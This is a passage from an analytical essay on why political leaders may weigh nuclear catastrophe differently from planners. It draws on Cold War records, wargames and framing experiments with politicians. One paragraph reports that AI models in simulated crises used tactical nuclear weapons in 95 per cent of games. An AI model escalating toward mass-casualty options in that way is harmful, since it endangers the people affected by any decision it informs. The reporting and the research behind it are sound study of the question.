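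According to the study, evaluations of the SIOP customarily left out casualties in the United States and allied countries, although planners expected at least 16 million in the United States alone. When the plan frightened Eisenhower, then, he was mainly reacting to what his own forces would do to other people. That reaction may do him credit, but we can learn little from it about how he would have weighed the loss of an American city.

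### Stalemate

In its 1962 report, the subcommittee imagined a war that began in Vietnam and spread. It found that "the net balance" favoured the United States whether the Soviet Union or the United States struck first.

A year later the conclusion had changed. The subcommittee simulated a war in each year from 1964 to 1968, once with each side striking first, and found that neither country could come out of a full exchange without very severe damage. Kennedy heard the results on 12 September 1963 and concluded that the two sides had reached a nuclear stalemate and that a first strike no longer offered an advantage.

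If the Soviets struck first in 1964, 409 of their weapons would get through and kill 93 million Americans. A US first strike would reduce those figures to 108 weapons and 63 million deaths. It would keep out about three-quarters of the Soviet megatonnage but prevent only about a third of the deaths, because the first hundred weapons to get through would cause most of them.

In an expected-loss calculation that counts only American lives, those 30 million justify striking first only if a Soviet attack is likely enough. Suppose that war could begin only with a Soviet attack if the United States waited, and that the chance of such an attack was *p*. Waiting would kill 93*p* million Americans on average, while striking first would kill 63 million for certain. Striking first is better only if *p* is greater than 63/93, or about 68 per cent. Unless Kennedy was more than two-thirds sure that the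 Soviets were about to attack, a planner who followed the arithmetic would have advised him to wait. His refusal is therefore as consistent with minimizing expected losses as it is with Bundy's account of political leaders.

The subcommittee also examined whether defences could limit the losses. It modelled hypothetical missile defences for 23 American cities and worked out how an enemy might beat them. One attack used some 3,600 warheads to exhaust the defences and killed 63 million of the 69 million people in those cities. In another, merchant ships under neutral flags lowered 100-megaton bombs into four harbours while agents planted smaller ones in the remaining cities. A third attack exploded 136 warheads outside the defended areas and killed 47 million city-dwellers with fallout. Shelters would have saved 30 million of them but were of little use against the other two attacks.

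General Leon Johnson, who directed the work, told Kennedy's council that "nuclear war is impossible if rational men control governments". Rusk was not convinced, and said that if each side believed the other would never use its weapons, one of them would be tempted to push the other beyond what it could tolerate.

### Johnson, Nixon, Brezhnev and Reagan

Lyndon Johnson persuaded Chief Justice Earl Warren to lead the inquiry into Kennedy's assassination by telling him that possibly a hundred million lives were at stake, according to the journalist David Wise. Yet for most of his presidency Johnson left in force dangerous orders that Burr describes. Eisenhower had given commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if the president was dead or out of reach. Kennedy had kept the arrangement because he did not want to overrule the commander of D-Day on a major military decision. Under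 the instructions that stood until October 1968, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or an accident. Johnson changed the orders the day after his advisers told him "This was dangerous".

Richard Nixon took part in a war-plan exercise in May 1969, and his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, noted in his diary that the president seemed worried by the "lightly tossed-about millions of deaths". A diary entry is better evidence than a memoir, though Haldeman was still guessing at what Nixon felt. That October, Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert around the world, hoping to alarm Moscow into helping him end the war in Vietnam.

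*Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (Hines et al., 1995) includes General Andrian Danilevich's account of a 1972 exercise. The General Staff briefed Leonid Brezhnev on an American first strike that would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy most of the country's industry. Then they asked him to press a button that would launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he kept asking his defence minister whether this was really an exercise. Danilevich told the story to American interviewers some twenty years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when a former general had reasons to present its leaders as peaceful. But it is an odd story to invent, and it is some of the best evidence that Bundy was right about the Kremlin, although Brezhnev went on building missiles for the rest of the decade.

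Ronald Reagan watched a similar exercise in 1982. His aide Thomas Reed recalled in *At the Abyss* (2004) that red dots marking Soviet warheads spread over a map until they covered the country. In his diary in November 1983, Reagan called a briefing on the war plan "a most sobering experience." That month, new American missiles began arriving in West Germany, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks in Geneva.

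### The odds over Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis is the best test of how a leader acts when the calculations favour him. In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. That August, the subcommittee's report had predicted that the United States would come out ahead in a nuclear war. The actual American lead was even larger than the forecasts for later years implied, because the Soviet Union had only a few unreliable intercontinental missiles and a small force of long-range bombers.

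McNamara wrote in *Blundering into Disaster* (1986) that the United States under Kennedy had about 17 times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union, but that he and Kennedy never considered a nuclear attack because tens of Soviet weapons would have survived and killed millions of Americans. In later years he came to agree with Bundy that even a single warhead on an American city was more than a president should risk.

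McNamara wrote that 24 years after the event, when he was campaigning against nuclear weapons. Records from 1962 partly support his account. On the first day of the crisis, a White House tape recorded him saying that the missiles in Cuba did not change the strategic balance at all. When Kennedy considered a conventional air strike on the missile sites, Taylor told him that the best the military could promise was to destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, partly because some missiles might survive a strike, but also because he worried that Khrushchev would seize Berlin in return and that a surprise attack would look like Pearl Harbor.

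Even so, the blockade was a gamble. American strategic forces went to Defcon 2, one step below war, for the only time in the Cold War, and an eighth of the strategic bombers were in the air carrying nuclear weapons. General Thomas Power, who commanded them, sent the order uncoded, apparently so that the Soviets would hear it. Sorensen wrote in *Kennedy* (1965) that the president later put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

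If war had killed 48 million Americans, the low figure from the 1961 briefing, the expected loss was 16 million lives at Kennedy's one-in-three chance of war and 480,000 at Bundy's one in 100. Both totals are probably too high, because the briefers had assumed a stronger Soviet force than existed in 1962. But Kennedy's figure is still 33 times Bundy's, and Douglas Dillon saw no real risk at all. Their estimates differed so much that it's hard to say what risk any of them believed he was accepting.

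Hindsight distorts all of these numbers. Kennedy gave his odds after he had won, when high odds made the victory look greater, and Bundy's low odds made Kennedy's handling of the crisis easier to defend. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that Robert Kennedy had warned the Soviet ambassador that the military might overthrow the president, but the memoirs' American editors found no evidence that the president feared this. Kennedy's advisers also didn't know everything that could have gone wrong. McNamara learned only decades later that the Soviet troops in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion.

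If Kennedy really did believe in odds of one in three, though, he accepted a large chance of losing far more than one city when he could have left the missiles where they were, with much less immediate danger. His own defense secretary thought the missiles made no military difference. But Kennedy had publicly promised not to tolerate such weapons in Cuba, and he believed that backing down would hurt him politically at home and might tempt Khrushchev to move on Berlin. His choice would still be consistent with Bundy's 1969 sentence, since he never knowingly made a decision that *would* bring down the bomb, but it would contradict the idea that leaders refuse even a modest chance of it.

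Khrushchev's behaviour fits the same pattern. In a paper on his public statements, the CIA (1960) noted that he admitted the West could inflict "great calamities" on the Soviet Union, and that he did not seem to think his country could win a general war on acceptable terms. Two years later he secretly sent the missiles to Cuba. Once the danger was obvious, Khrushchev withdrew them, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

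### Mao and Castro

Some leaders spoke as if enormous losses were bearable. In November 1957 Mao Zedong told a meeting of Communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half. He said the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, and the whole world would become socialist.

Mao had no nuclear weapons at the time and wanted the Soviet Union to stand up to the Americans, so he risked little by talking this way. A weaker country also had good reason to seem impossible to frighten. In October 1969, when China's leaders feared a Soviet nuclear attack after fighting on the border, Mao and most of the others left Beijing, which suggests that they did not see the loss of the capital as a minor matter.

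Fidel Castro is a stronger counterexample to the claim that political leaders reject catastrophic losses. On the night of 26 October 1962 he wrote to Khrushchev that an American attack on Cuba was almost certain within days. He urged that, if the Americans invaded, the Soviet Union should never let them use nuclear weapons first and should eliminate the danger for ever, however terrible that solution might be. According to McNamara, who asked him about it in Havana in 1992, Castro said he had recommended using the weapons and had expected Cuba to be totally destroyed.

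Khrushchev, who controlled the missiles, refused and told Castro that his proposal would have started a world war. Castro resembled the leader Wohlstetter and Rowen had worried about in 1959, who expects an attack anyway and so thinks he has little left to lose. In 2010 Castro told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that his advice had not been worth it, but he seems to have meant it at the time. Bundy wrote only about American and Soviet leaders, so his argument did not cover Castro.

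### One per cent a year

A risk that looks tolerable to each leader can become very large over several presidencies. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one war in 50 years is about 39.5 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

| Chance of war each year | Over 8 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 4.9 per cent |
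| 1 per cent | 7.7 per cent | 39.5 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 14.9 per cent | 63.6 per cent |

The actual risk came in bursts. If Kennedy's lower figure was right, the country ran as much risk in thirteen days of 1962 as it would have in 40 years at 1 per cent a year.

The long peace since then is weaker evidence of low risk than people tend to assume. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since. If the yearly risk had been 5 per cent, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been about 2 per cent, so a risk that high is hard to believe. But the chance would have been 46 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and 93 per cent at 0.1 per cent. The record favours the lower of those two risks by only about two to one, which is not enough to settle whether these leaders were careful or lucky.

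## Do politicians judge catastrophic losses differently when researchers test them?

Very few people have had to decide whether to start a nuclear war, and most of them left incomplete or self-serving accounts of their thinking. Researchers have looked for better evidence in wargames, where officials act out such decisions, and in experiments in which politicians choose between hypothetical losses.

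### Officials who had to decide

In a political-military wargame, the players act as a government in an invented crisis and afterwards discuss why they did what they did. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the declassified records of such games. He had 26 of them, played by senior American officials and officers between 1958 and 1972. In many of the games the players never used nuclear weapons, and Pauly searched the records for their reasons. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, a published review of the study, gives the number of games in which each reason came up:

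| Reason for holding back | Games |
|---|---|
| Fear of nuclear retaliation | 12 |
| Nuclear weapons were unnecessary or would not work well | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |

Bundy, who took part in some of these wargames, would have expected fear of retaliation to come first. The nine games in which players doubted the weapons would be useful are weaker evidence for his claim, since a player who rejects a weapon because it won't work has not revealed how many deaths he would accept.

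The players were senior, but they were not presidents and no voter would punish them for the result of a game, so they were closer to planners than to political leaders. Yet many of them refused to use the weapons when they had to make the decision themselves, even in a game. Part of the gap between planners and political leaders may therefore come from having to make the decision, regardless of who makes it.

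*Politically unthinkable?* (Michaels, 2024) reports Pauly's finding that some players held back because they thought the president opposed nuclear use. After a 1972 game called EPSILON, participants reported "grave uncertainty" over whether political leaders would ever agree to a nuclear strike, even in a bigger war than the one they had just played. If their doubts were typical, some of the people who worked with the war plans shared Bundy's view that political leaders would refuse to carry them out.

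Ludvik admires the study but has several objections, including that players know nothing real depends on a wargame. Pauly replies that the players found the games lifelike. Thomas Schelling had run some a few months before the Cuban missile crisis, and during the crisis the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". The remark shows that the plots were plausible, but not that any player felt the fear they would feel in a real crisis.

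A more damaging objection is that Pauly gives very little detail about most of the scenarios. He describes one, POLEX I, only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which NATO did not intervene, nobody would expect the players to use nuclear weapons, so their restraint would not be evidence that they were reluctant to use them.

Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. Pauly classified the EPSILON discussion as fear of retaliation, though the same players had said they saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting before them. Pauly classified another game, DETEX, as ambiguous. Its designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive as possible, but the players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks. Players also usually gave more than one reason. They cited retaliation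 alone in five games and practicality alone in one, but never reputation or ethics alone, so we can't tell from the records whether either of those would have been enough to stop them from using nuclear weapons.

Ludvik takes the scarcity of ethical arguments as a sign that few policymakers felt a moral taboo against nuclear weapons. But people do not always state their moral reasons, especially in front of colleagues. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* finds moral judgement in how RAND's players conducted their games in the 1950s, even though they seldom talked in moral terms.

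Michaels notes that planners' scenarios often include nuclear strikes, although no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. He attributes this difference to the scenarios usually beginning after a leader has decided to use the weapons. In 2015, for example, the Pakistani general Khalid Kidwai described a hypothetical Indian invasion by eight or nine armoured brigades to explain why his country needed short-range nuclear weapons. Michaels doubts that Pakistan's leaders would use them so early when they had a large army to send first. He may be too confident, since the absence of nuclear use since 1945 is only modest evidence of how leaders would behave. But he is right that an analyst who starts with the weapons already in use has skipped the decision Bundy was writing about.

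### Cabinets with a cyberweapon

Pauly could study only games the government had already played. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, designed their own and ran it with 115 teams and 580 players. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country with nuclear weapons. In one scenario, a neighbour of equal strength stirs up a revolt in a border region and takes over the region. In a second, the neighbour invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

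The researchers varied what the teams believed about nuclear command systems. Some teams learned that they had a cyberweapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them. Others learned both of these things, or neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second. Players said they wanted to "avoid catastrophic losses and deaths", and one player acting as head of state reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the cabinet for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

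Every team that used nuclear weapons had the cyberweapon. Of the teams that had it and faced no such threat themselves, 21 per cent used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 per cent when both sides had one. This fits Bundy's exception for a state that sees a good chance of disarming its enemy completely. It also suggests that fear of retaliation explains much of the other teams' restraint. Schneider and colleagues credit a strong nuclear taboo, but a taboo alone would not explain why only teams with a way to block retaliation broke it.

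The teams that held back still took large risks. In the second scenario, 81 per cent put their nuclear forces on alert. More than 80 per cent of the teams with the cyberweapon used it, often because they thought it less likely to escalate the war than an air strike. Over 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon included it in their plans anyway. Forty-three teams planned to attack the enemy's nuclear forces in some way. Some teams that feared for their own command system authorised lower-ranking officers to launch, or left the decision to an automatic system. Players meant these moves to prevent a nuclear strike on their country, but a frightened enemy could easily have read them as preparations to launch one.

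The game had no live opponent, so no team found out how the enemy would have responded. Most players were experienced professionals, and 27 per cent had a background in government, but the results do not separate those who had held elected office from the rest.

Players behave very differently when the only consequence of a nuclear strike is lost points. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, analysed 425 online games in which three players competed for territory and resources on a map of hexagons. Two of the three had nuclear weapons, and the most powerful card permanently destroyed six hexagons. Their statistical results imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of the games. Some players may have waited until the last round, when nobody could hit back, but the figure is still above 60 per cent when that round is excluded.

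Reddie and Goldblum found negligible differences between games with more and fewer players who had worked in national security or knew about nuclear weapons. They also cite a 2022 comparison by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found little quantitative evidence that elites behave differently from other people. Pauly, however, found his officials much more cautious than the Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Senior people may be more careful when a game resembles their own work, but a comparison with one set of students is weak evidence for that.

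In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported that AI models playing against each other in simulated crises used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that this is evidence about the models and only weak evidence about human leaders. They suspect that the models learned from the published literature on nuclear strategy, which is full of threats and resolve, and from official statements that overstate how ready governments are to use the weapons. The private discussions in which officials express their doubts are rarely published, so if Panda and Reddie are right, the models learned about nuclear strategy mostly from planners.

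### Six hundred lives

Wargames are rich in detail but seldom include elected politicians. Experiments can reach more of them by asking a much simpler question. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, put a well-known one to 154 members of parliament: 82 in Belgium, 43 in Canada and 29 in Israel. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had introduced it in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and the politician must choose between two responses. Some of the politicians read about deaths, others about lives saved. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* (2014) sets out the options:

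| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 400 people die | A one-third chance that nobody dies, and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die |
| Lives saved | 200 people survive | A one-third chance that all 600 survive, and a two-thirds chance that nobody does |

The two rows describe the same choice. Every option has an expected loss of 400 deaths, since 2/3 × 600 = 400, so a planner who looked only at expected loss would have no preference.

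The politicians' answers depended heavily on the wording. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* give these shares for people who took the gamble, with the 95 per cent confidence interval in brackets:

| Wording | Members of parliament | 1,557 citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 80% (69–88) | 71% (67–74) |
| Lives saved | 41% (32–52) | 36% (33–39) |

The politicians gambled somewhat more often than the citizens under both wordings, but the intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The effect of the wording is much too large to be due to chance, at least in Belgium and Canada. In Israel the share of politicians who gambled rose only from 53 to 69 per cent, which could easily be chance in a sample of 29.

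When the options were described in terms of deaths, four out of five politicians rejected one that limited the toll to 400 and chose a gamble that would probably kill 600, apparently because only the gamble might save everyone. Their refusal to accept a large loss led them to take a reckless risk. This result is evidence against the view that political leaders always avoid the worst outcome.

Bundy's leader does not face this problem because he can avoid losing a city by declining to attack. The politicians in the experiment did not have that option, and Castro believed in 1962 that he didn't either. Suppose that an enemy is about to destroy a city of 500,000 people, and that a pre-emptive strike has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of raising the death toll to 750,000. The expected toll is 500,000 either way. A leader who answered like most of these politicians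 would order the strike because he could not accept losing the city.

Kennedy's blockade of Cuba is weak evidence for the same explanation. Leaving the missiles in place would have meant a certain political defeat, but almost any risky decision looks like an escape from a certain loss if one picks the loss afterwards. We also cannot tell from this experiment whether a politician who gambles with 600 lives would gamble with 60 million. Six hundred deaths would be a national tragedy, but the country would carry on much as before.

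The effect of wording matters for planners too, because they write the briefings. McNamara's 1965 table listed how many Americans would die under each civil defence programme. He could have used the same estimates to list how many would live. On this evidence, a leader who read the number of survivors would be more inclined to choose a guaranteed outcome over a gamble than one who read the number of deaths.

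Sheffer and colleagues found a clearer difference between politicians and citizens when they asked about money. They described a $500 million government loan programme that had failed to earn back its cost. The department in charge wanted another $100 million and projected that this would recover the whole shortfall. Of 382 members of parliament, 84 per cent would vote for the extra money, compared with 71 per cent of citizens. The researchers took this as a sign that politicians are especially prone to putting more money into failing programmes to try to recover what has been lost.

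That reading is open to doubt. A larger past loss should make the temptation stronger, yet support was 86 per cent when the programme was $50 million short and 81 per cent when it was $200 million short. If the department's projection was correct, the extra money was also an excellent investment. Perhaps the politicians trusted the officials' forecast more than the citizens did, which would be a different weakness.

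### When voters are watching

Political leaders differ from planners partly in having to answer for the result. In the disease experiment, Sheffer and colleagues gave some politicians a version that stressed this accountability. Sixty per cent chose the gamble under low accountability and 54 per cent under high accountability, a difference too small to mean much in a group of this size. With high accountability, the share fell from 65 to 45 per cent in Belgium but rose from 52 to 68 per cent in Canada.

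Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, then tried a modified version on 440 local politicians across the United States. They reminded some of the politicians that the decision was public and could affect their chances at the next election. Those who were reminded took significantly more risks, but only if they wanted to be re-elected.

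Before these experiments, some political scientists expected blame avoidance to make politicians cautious, while others expected politicians in trouble to gamble to save themselves. The American result favours the second group. It also fits poorly with the idea that responsibility explains why leaders are more careful than planners, because the people with the most to lose at the polls took the most risks. I would not put too much weight on it, because the study in three parliaments found no consistent effect and city councillors do not command nuclear forces. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an election will restrain a leader.

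In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, Fatas and colleagues gave politicians a series of political choices with stated probabilities. Like most people, the politicians broke the rules of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. But they seemed more rational than a group of students and were less eager to gamble when facing losses. This need not contradict the parliamentary results, because Sheffer and colleagues compared politicians with a cross-section of adults, and politicians could gamble less than students but about as much as their own voters.

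The stereotype of the timid official also has little support. *Are Public Managers More Risk Averse* reports experiments in which government managers were no more risk-averse or attached to the status quo than managers in private firms.

### One large accident or many small ones

None of these experiments tests catastrophe aversion directly, but Hubert, Barny and Moatti (1991) came closer in *Elicitation of Decision‐Makers' Preferences for Management of Major Hazards*. They used a questionnaire to work out how much weight each decision-maker in and around the French city of Lyon gave to a catastrophic industrial accident compared with more ordinary ones. The decision-makers were strongly averse to catastrophes. The researchers concluded that regulators who give extra weight to accidents with many deaths are doing what decision-makers would want.

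Only 23 people took part, and they included most of the area's decision-makers on the subject. The survey is therefore a good guide to Lyon around 1990, but a small basis for claims about political leaders in general.

A proper test of the gap between leaders and planners would give both groups the same choices and compare their answers. Carlsson, Daruvala and Jaldell (2012), in *Do administrators have the same priorities for risk reductions*, made this kind of comparison between public administrators and ordinary citizens. They asked both groups to imagine themselves as policymakers and choose between safety projects, some of which would prevent large accidents and others small ones. The study compared planners with voters but did not include politicians.

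The Lyon survey and the disease experiment seem to conflict. Someone with a strong aversion to catastrophes should think 600 deaths more than one and a half times as bad as 400, and so should prefer a certain loss of 400 lives to a two-thirds chance of losing 600. Yet most of the politicians chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths.

The groups and the sizes of the disasters differed, which may fully explain the different results. But the questions also differed. The people in Lyon were judging accidents they might still prevent, while the members of parliament were asked about a disaster already under way, in which they could avoid accepting 400 deaths only by risking 600. The same minister might spend heavily to prevent a rare disaster and then, once it had begun, risk even more lives because he could not bring himself to accept the first deaths.

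## Why would a leader weigh one disaster more heavily than its expected loss?

The decision-makers in Lyon disliked catastrophes more than expected loss alone would suggest, and some Cold War leaders seem to have felt the same way about nuclear war. Their reasons are harder to establish. A leader might fear the blame or the disaster itself, think it wrong to put a price on lives, worry that the state would not survive, or doubt the planners' figures. Any of these could make him reject a risky plan, but they lead to different choices in other situations.

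A country might have to choose which of two hazards to live with. The smaller has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 1 million people, and the larger has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 10 million. Both have an expected loss of 1,000 deaths a year, so a planner who considered only expected loss would have no preference. A leader might prefer one, depending partly on what he fears.

### Blame

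In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward questions off the agenda, pass decisions to someone else, look for scapegoats or join the popular side. If a gamble with good odds fails, the planner who recommended it has still done the job properly, but the leader who took it may be blamed regardless of the odds.

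Experiments show that people blame others for bad luck. Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini (2013), in *Why Blame?*, recruited 554 economics students. In their main experiment, one student chose between a safe payment and a lottery on behalf of another, and a public roll of a die settled the lottery. The student who received the payment then decided how much of the experimenters' money, up to $15, to give to the chooser and to a bystander. Choosers got less when the option they had rejected would have paid more, although none of them could influence the die. This happened to those who had played safe as well as to those who had gambled, so caution doesn't protect a leader from this kind of blame.

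Brownback and Kuhn (2019) found in *Understanding Outcome Bias* that people punish bad luck even when they can see how much effort someone made. In their experiment, some players spent money to improve another player's chance of winning a prize. The other player saw the amount and could pay to punish them. Bad luck brought as much extra punishment as a cut in spending of 1.4 standard deviations. Outsiders with nothing at stake punished bad luck just as heavily. When the researchers hid the result until after the punishment, players responded twice as strongly to spending. Yet nearly 90 per cent chose to see the result first when it was free to do so.

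These were small sums in artificial games, and the evidence from real elections is less clear. Earlier research had found that voters punish the party in power for droughts and floods. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster damage, federal spending and presidential votes across 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. It found that damage had no statistically significant effect on the vote, although the estimate roughly doubled when the analysis counted only the year before the election.

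Voters responded to relief money. By one estimate, raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, which works out to roughly $27,000 for each extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection and hurricane planning, had no measurable effect on the vote.

Yet a 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next four-year election cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for every dollar. Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar when they include later years and allow for interest and for the projects wearing out. This is an average, and the next dollar would save somewhat less if the government had already chosen the most urgent projects. But in the 2004 election cycle the government spent only 5 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief.

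Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't value prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. They also report that ballot measures to fund prevention passed about as often as other measures. They suggest that voters rarely hear about prevention spending, and they cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. Both studies could be right, because people who favour flood defences in a survey may still not notice when those defences prevent a flood. Whether voters don't value prevention or just don't notice it, a politician who wants votes has little reason to spend on it.

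Fear of blame can explain why a leader weighs one disaster more heavily than thousands of scattered road deaths, which nobody holds against him, but it can't explain why he would fear a huge disaster more than a smaller one. A leader can lose office only once. Suppose two hazards have the same expected deaths, but one would kill 10 million people and the other, which is ten times as likely, would kill 1 million. If either would end his career just as surely, a leader who cares only about blame should choose the larger hazard because it is less likely to happen, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion. Blame also doesn't reliably make politicians careful. Some American local politicians took more risks when researchers reminded them of the next election.

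### Fear and certainty

Loss aversion, a popular explanation for caution, doesn't explain why a leader would weigh one of two hazards more heavily when their expected losses are equal. It means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, so if he counts every loss double, both hazards look twice as bad and remain equal. Loss aversion matters when he compares a loss with a gain. For example, he might want an advantage worth two cities before he would give up one. Bundy's leader would refuse even that trade, so he must have another reason.

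People also give too much weight to small chances of disaster, a pattern the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in their work on prospect theory. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) explains in *Probability Neglect* that most people prefer a certain loss to a gamble with a smaller expected loss if the gamble carries a small chance of catastrophe, which is why they buy insurance. People also give extra weight to certainty, so cutting a risk from 1 per cent to zero feels more valuable than cutting it from 2 per cent to 1. But the wish to avoid a certain loss can make people reckless, as it did when members of parliament gambled with 600 lives rather than accept 400 certain deaths.

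Sunstein argues that strong emotion can make people almost ignore the odds, which he calls probability neglect. A cautious person might pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900. But caution would not explain also paying $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of the same loss, because the expected loss has fallen from 90 cents to less than one cent.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, report two experiments in which people gave little weight to the probability of a bad outcome. In one, people read a vivid description of the cancer that arsenic in drinking water can cause, and the amount they would pay to remove the risk did not change when the risk varied tenfold. In the other, people asked for about as much money to face a 1 per cent chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to face a certain one.

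The psychologist Paul Slovic found that people especially dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and able to kill many people at once. In surveys he described in *Science* in 1987, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The League members expected nuclear power to kill very few people in a normal year, but they feared what might happen in a disastrous one.

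But people are also poor at feeling the difference between large death tolls. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) cites an experiment by Slovic and others in which people rated one war as only twice as large as another, though it had eight times the death toll. If the same pattern held at every scale, how bad a disaster feels would grow with the cube root of the deaths, and 10 million deaths would feel only about 2.2 times as bad as 1 million. A leader who felt this way but took the odds seriously would choose the larger hazard, since it is ten times less likely. He would choose the smaller one only if dread had made him stop thinking about the odds.

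If dread moves a leader, how planners present a danger should matter even when the numbers stay the same. Cold War briefings offer some support for this. Brezhnev was visibly shaken when he had to press a button, while Eisenhower made no recorded comment on an estimate of 50 million American dead. These are only two men, though, and such fear may not last, since Brezhnev went on building missiles.

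### Lives against money

Some comparisons offend people before anyone has calculated the costs and benefits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-offs" for exchanges of something people hold sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In experiments he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on saving a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him for choosing the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so immediately. In another version, where the administrator could save only one of two boys, people thought better of him if he took his time.

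A planner's work consists largely of comparisons like the one between the boy and the money, but a leader who makes them openly risks condemnation whichever option he picks.

A leader who objects to trading lives for strategic advantage should care about what he would gain by taking a risk. He might refuse to endanger a city for a lead in warheads but agree to endanger it to save another city, even if the expected loss was the same. His objection would give him no reason to prefer one of the two hazards, because that choice weighs lives against lives. He might also accept a risk more readily if its purpose were described differently. Few Americans would have wanted to risk New York for "access" to West Berlin, but many might have risked it for the freedom of two million people.

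Officials seem to have felt the taboo less in private. McNamara's secret memorandum to Johnson compared the cost of shelters with the number of Americans they would save, and he rejected a programme that would have saved about 20 million people in a war. Players in the wargames that Pauly studied seldom raised ethical objections either. Tetlock's experiments are better evidence of how people judge a decision-maker than of how the decision-maker thinks. A leader may avoid weighing lives against money because he believes it is wrong, or only because others would be appalled. McNamara's memorandum suggests that the second reason mattered more for some officials.

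### The survival of the state

Planners' tables usually listed deaths, ruined industry and years of recovery. A head of government is also responsible for preserving the state, including a government that can give orders, working courts and a population that still accepts both. The state can collapse all at once rather than gradually as deaths add up.

This could easily lead a leader to prefer one of the two hazards, even though their expected losses are equal. Suppose the country has 50 million people and could still govern itself after losing 1 million, but its state would collapse if it lost 10 million. The larger disaster would be more than ten times as bad as the smaller, because the survivors would also lose their state. A leader who feels responsible for the state would choose the smaller hazard, even though it is ten times as likely to happen.

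Planners sometimes recognised that a nation could lose more than lives and wealth. The Net Evaluation staff asked whether the United States would "survive as a nation", and the 1961 report described an attack that shattered the federal government. But Kahn's table gave only deaths and years of economic recovery. A leader could believe every number in it and still think it left out the worst part of the loss.

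However, concern for national survival cannot explain Bundy's claim about a single city. A city of 500,000 people held less than 0.3 per cent of the US population in 1960, and the country would have survived losing it. A leader concerned only with survival would reject a full nuclear war but might accept the loss of one city if he was sure the war would end there. He could rarely be sure of that, so Bundy's one-city limit may partly reflect fear of what would follow the first bomb.

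If survival is the main concern, leaders of small countries should be the most careful, since one bomb could destroy a city-state. Losing the capital should also frighten a leader more than losing a larger city elsewhere. Castro does not fit this pattern easily, because he led a small country and urged a nuclear strike that he expected to destroy it completely. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, warns that theories of deterrence assume a leader wants to preserve his state and his own life. She doubts that the prospect of everyone else dying with him would deter a narcissistic leader with a painful terminal illness. Few institutions could restrain such a leader in a regime built around him.

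### Doubts about the numbers

A leader may also think the planners have made a mistake. In that case he can use their method and still reach a different answer.

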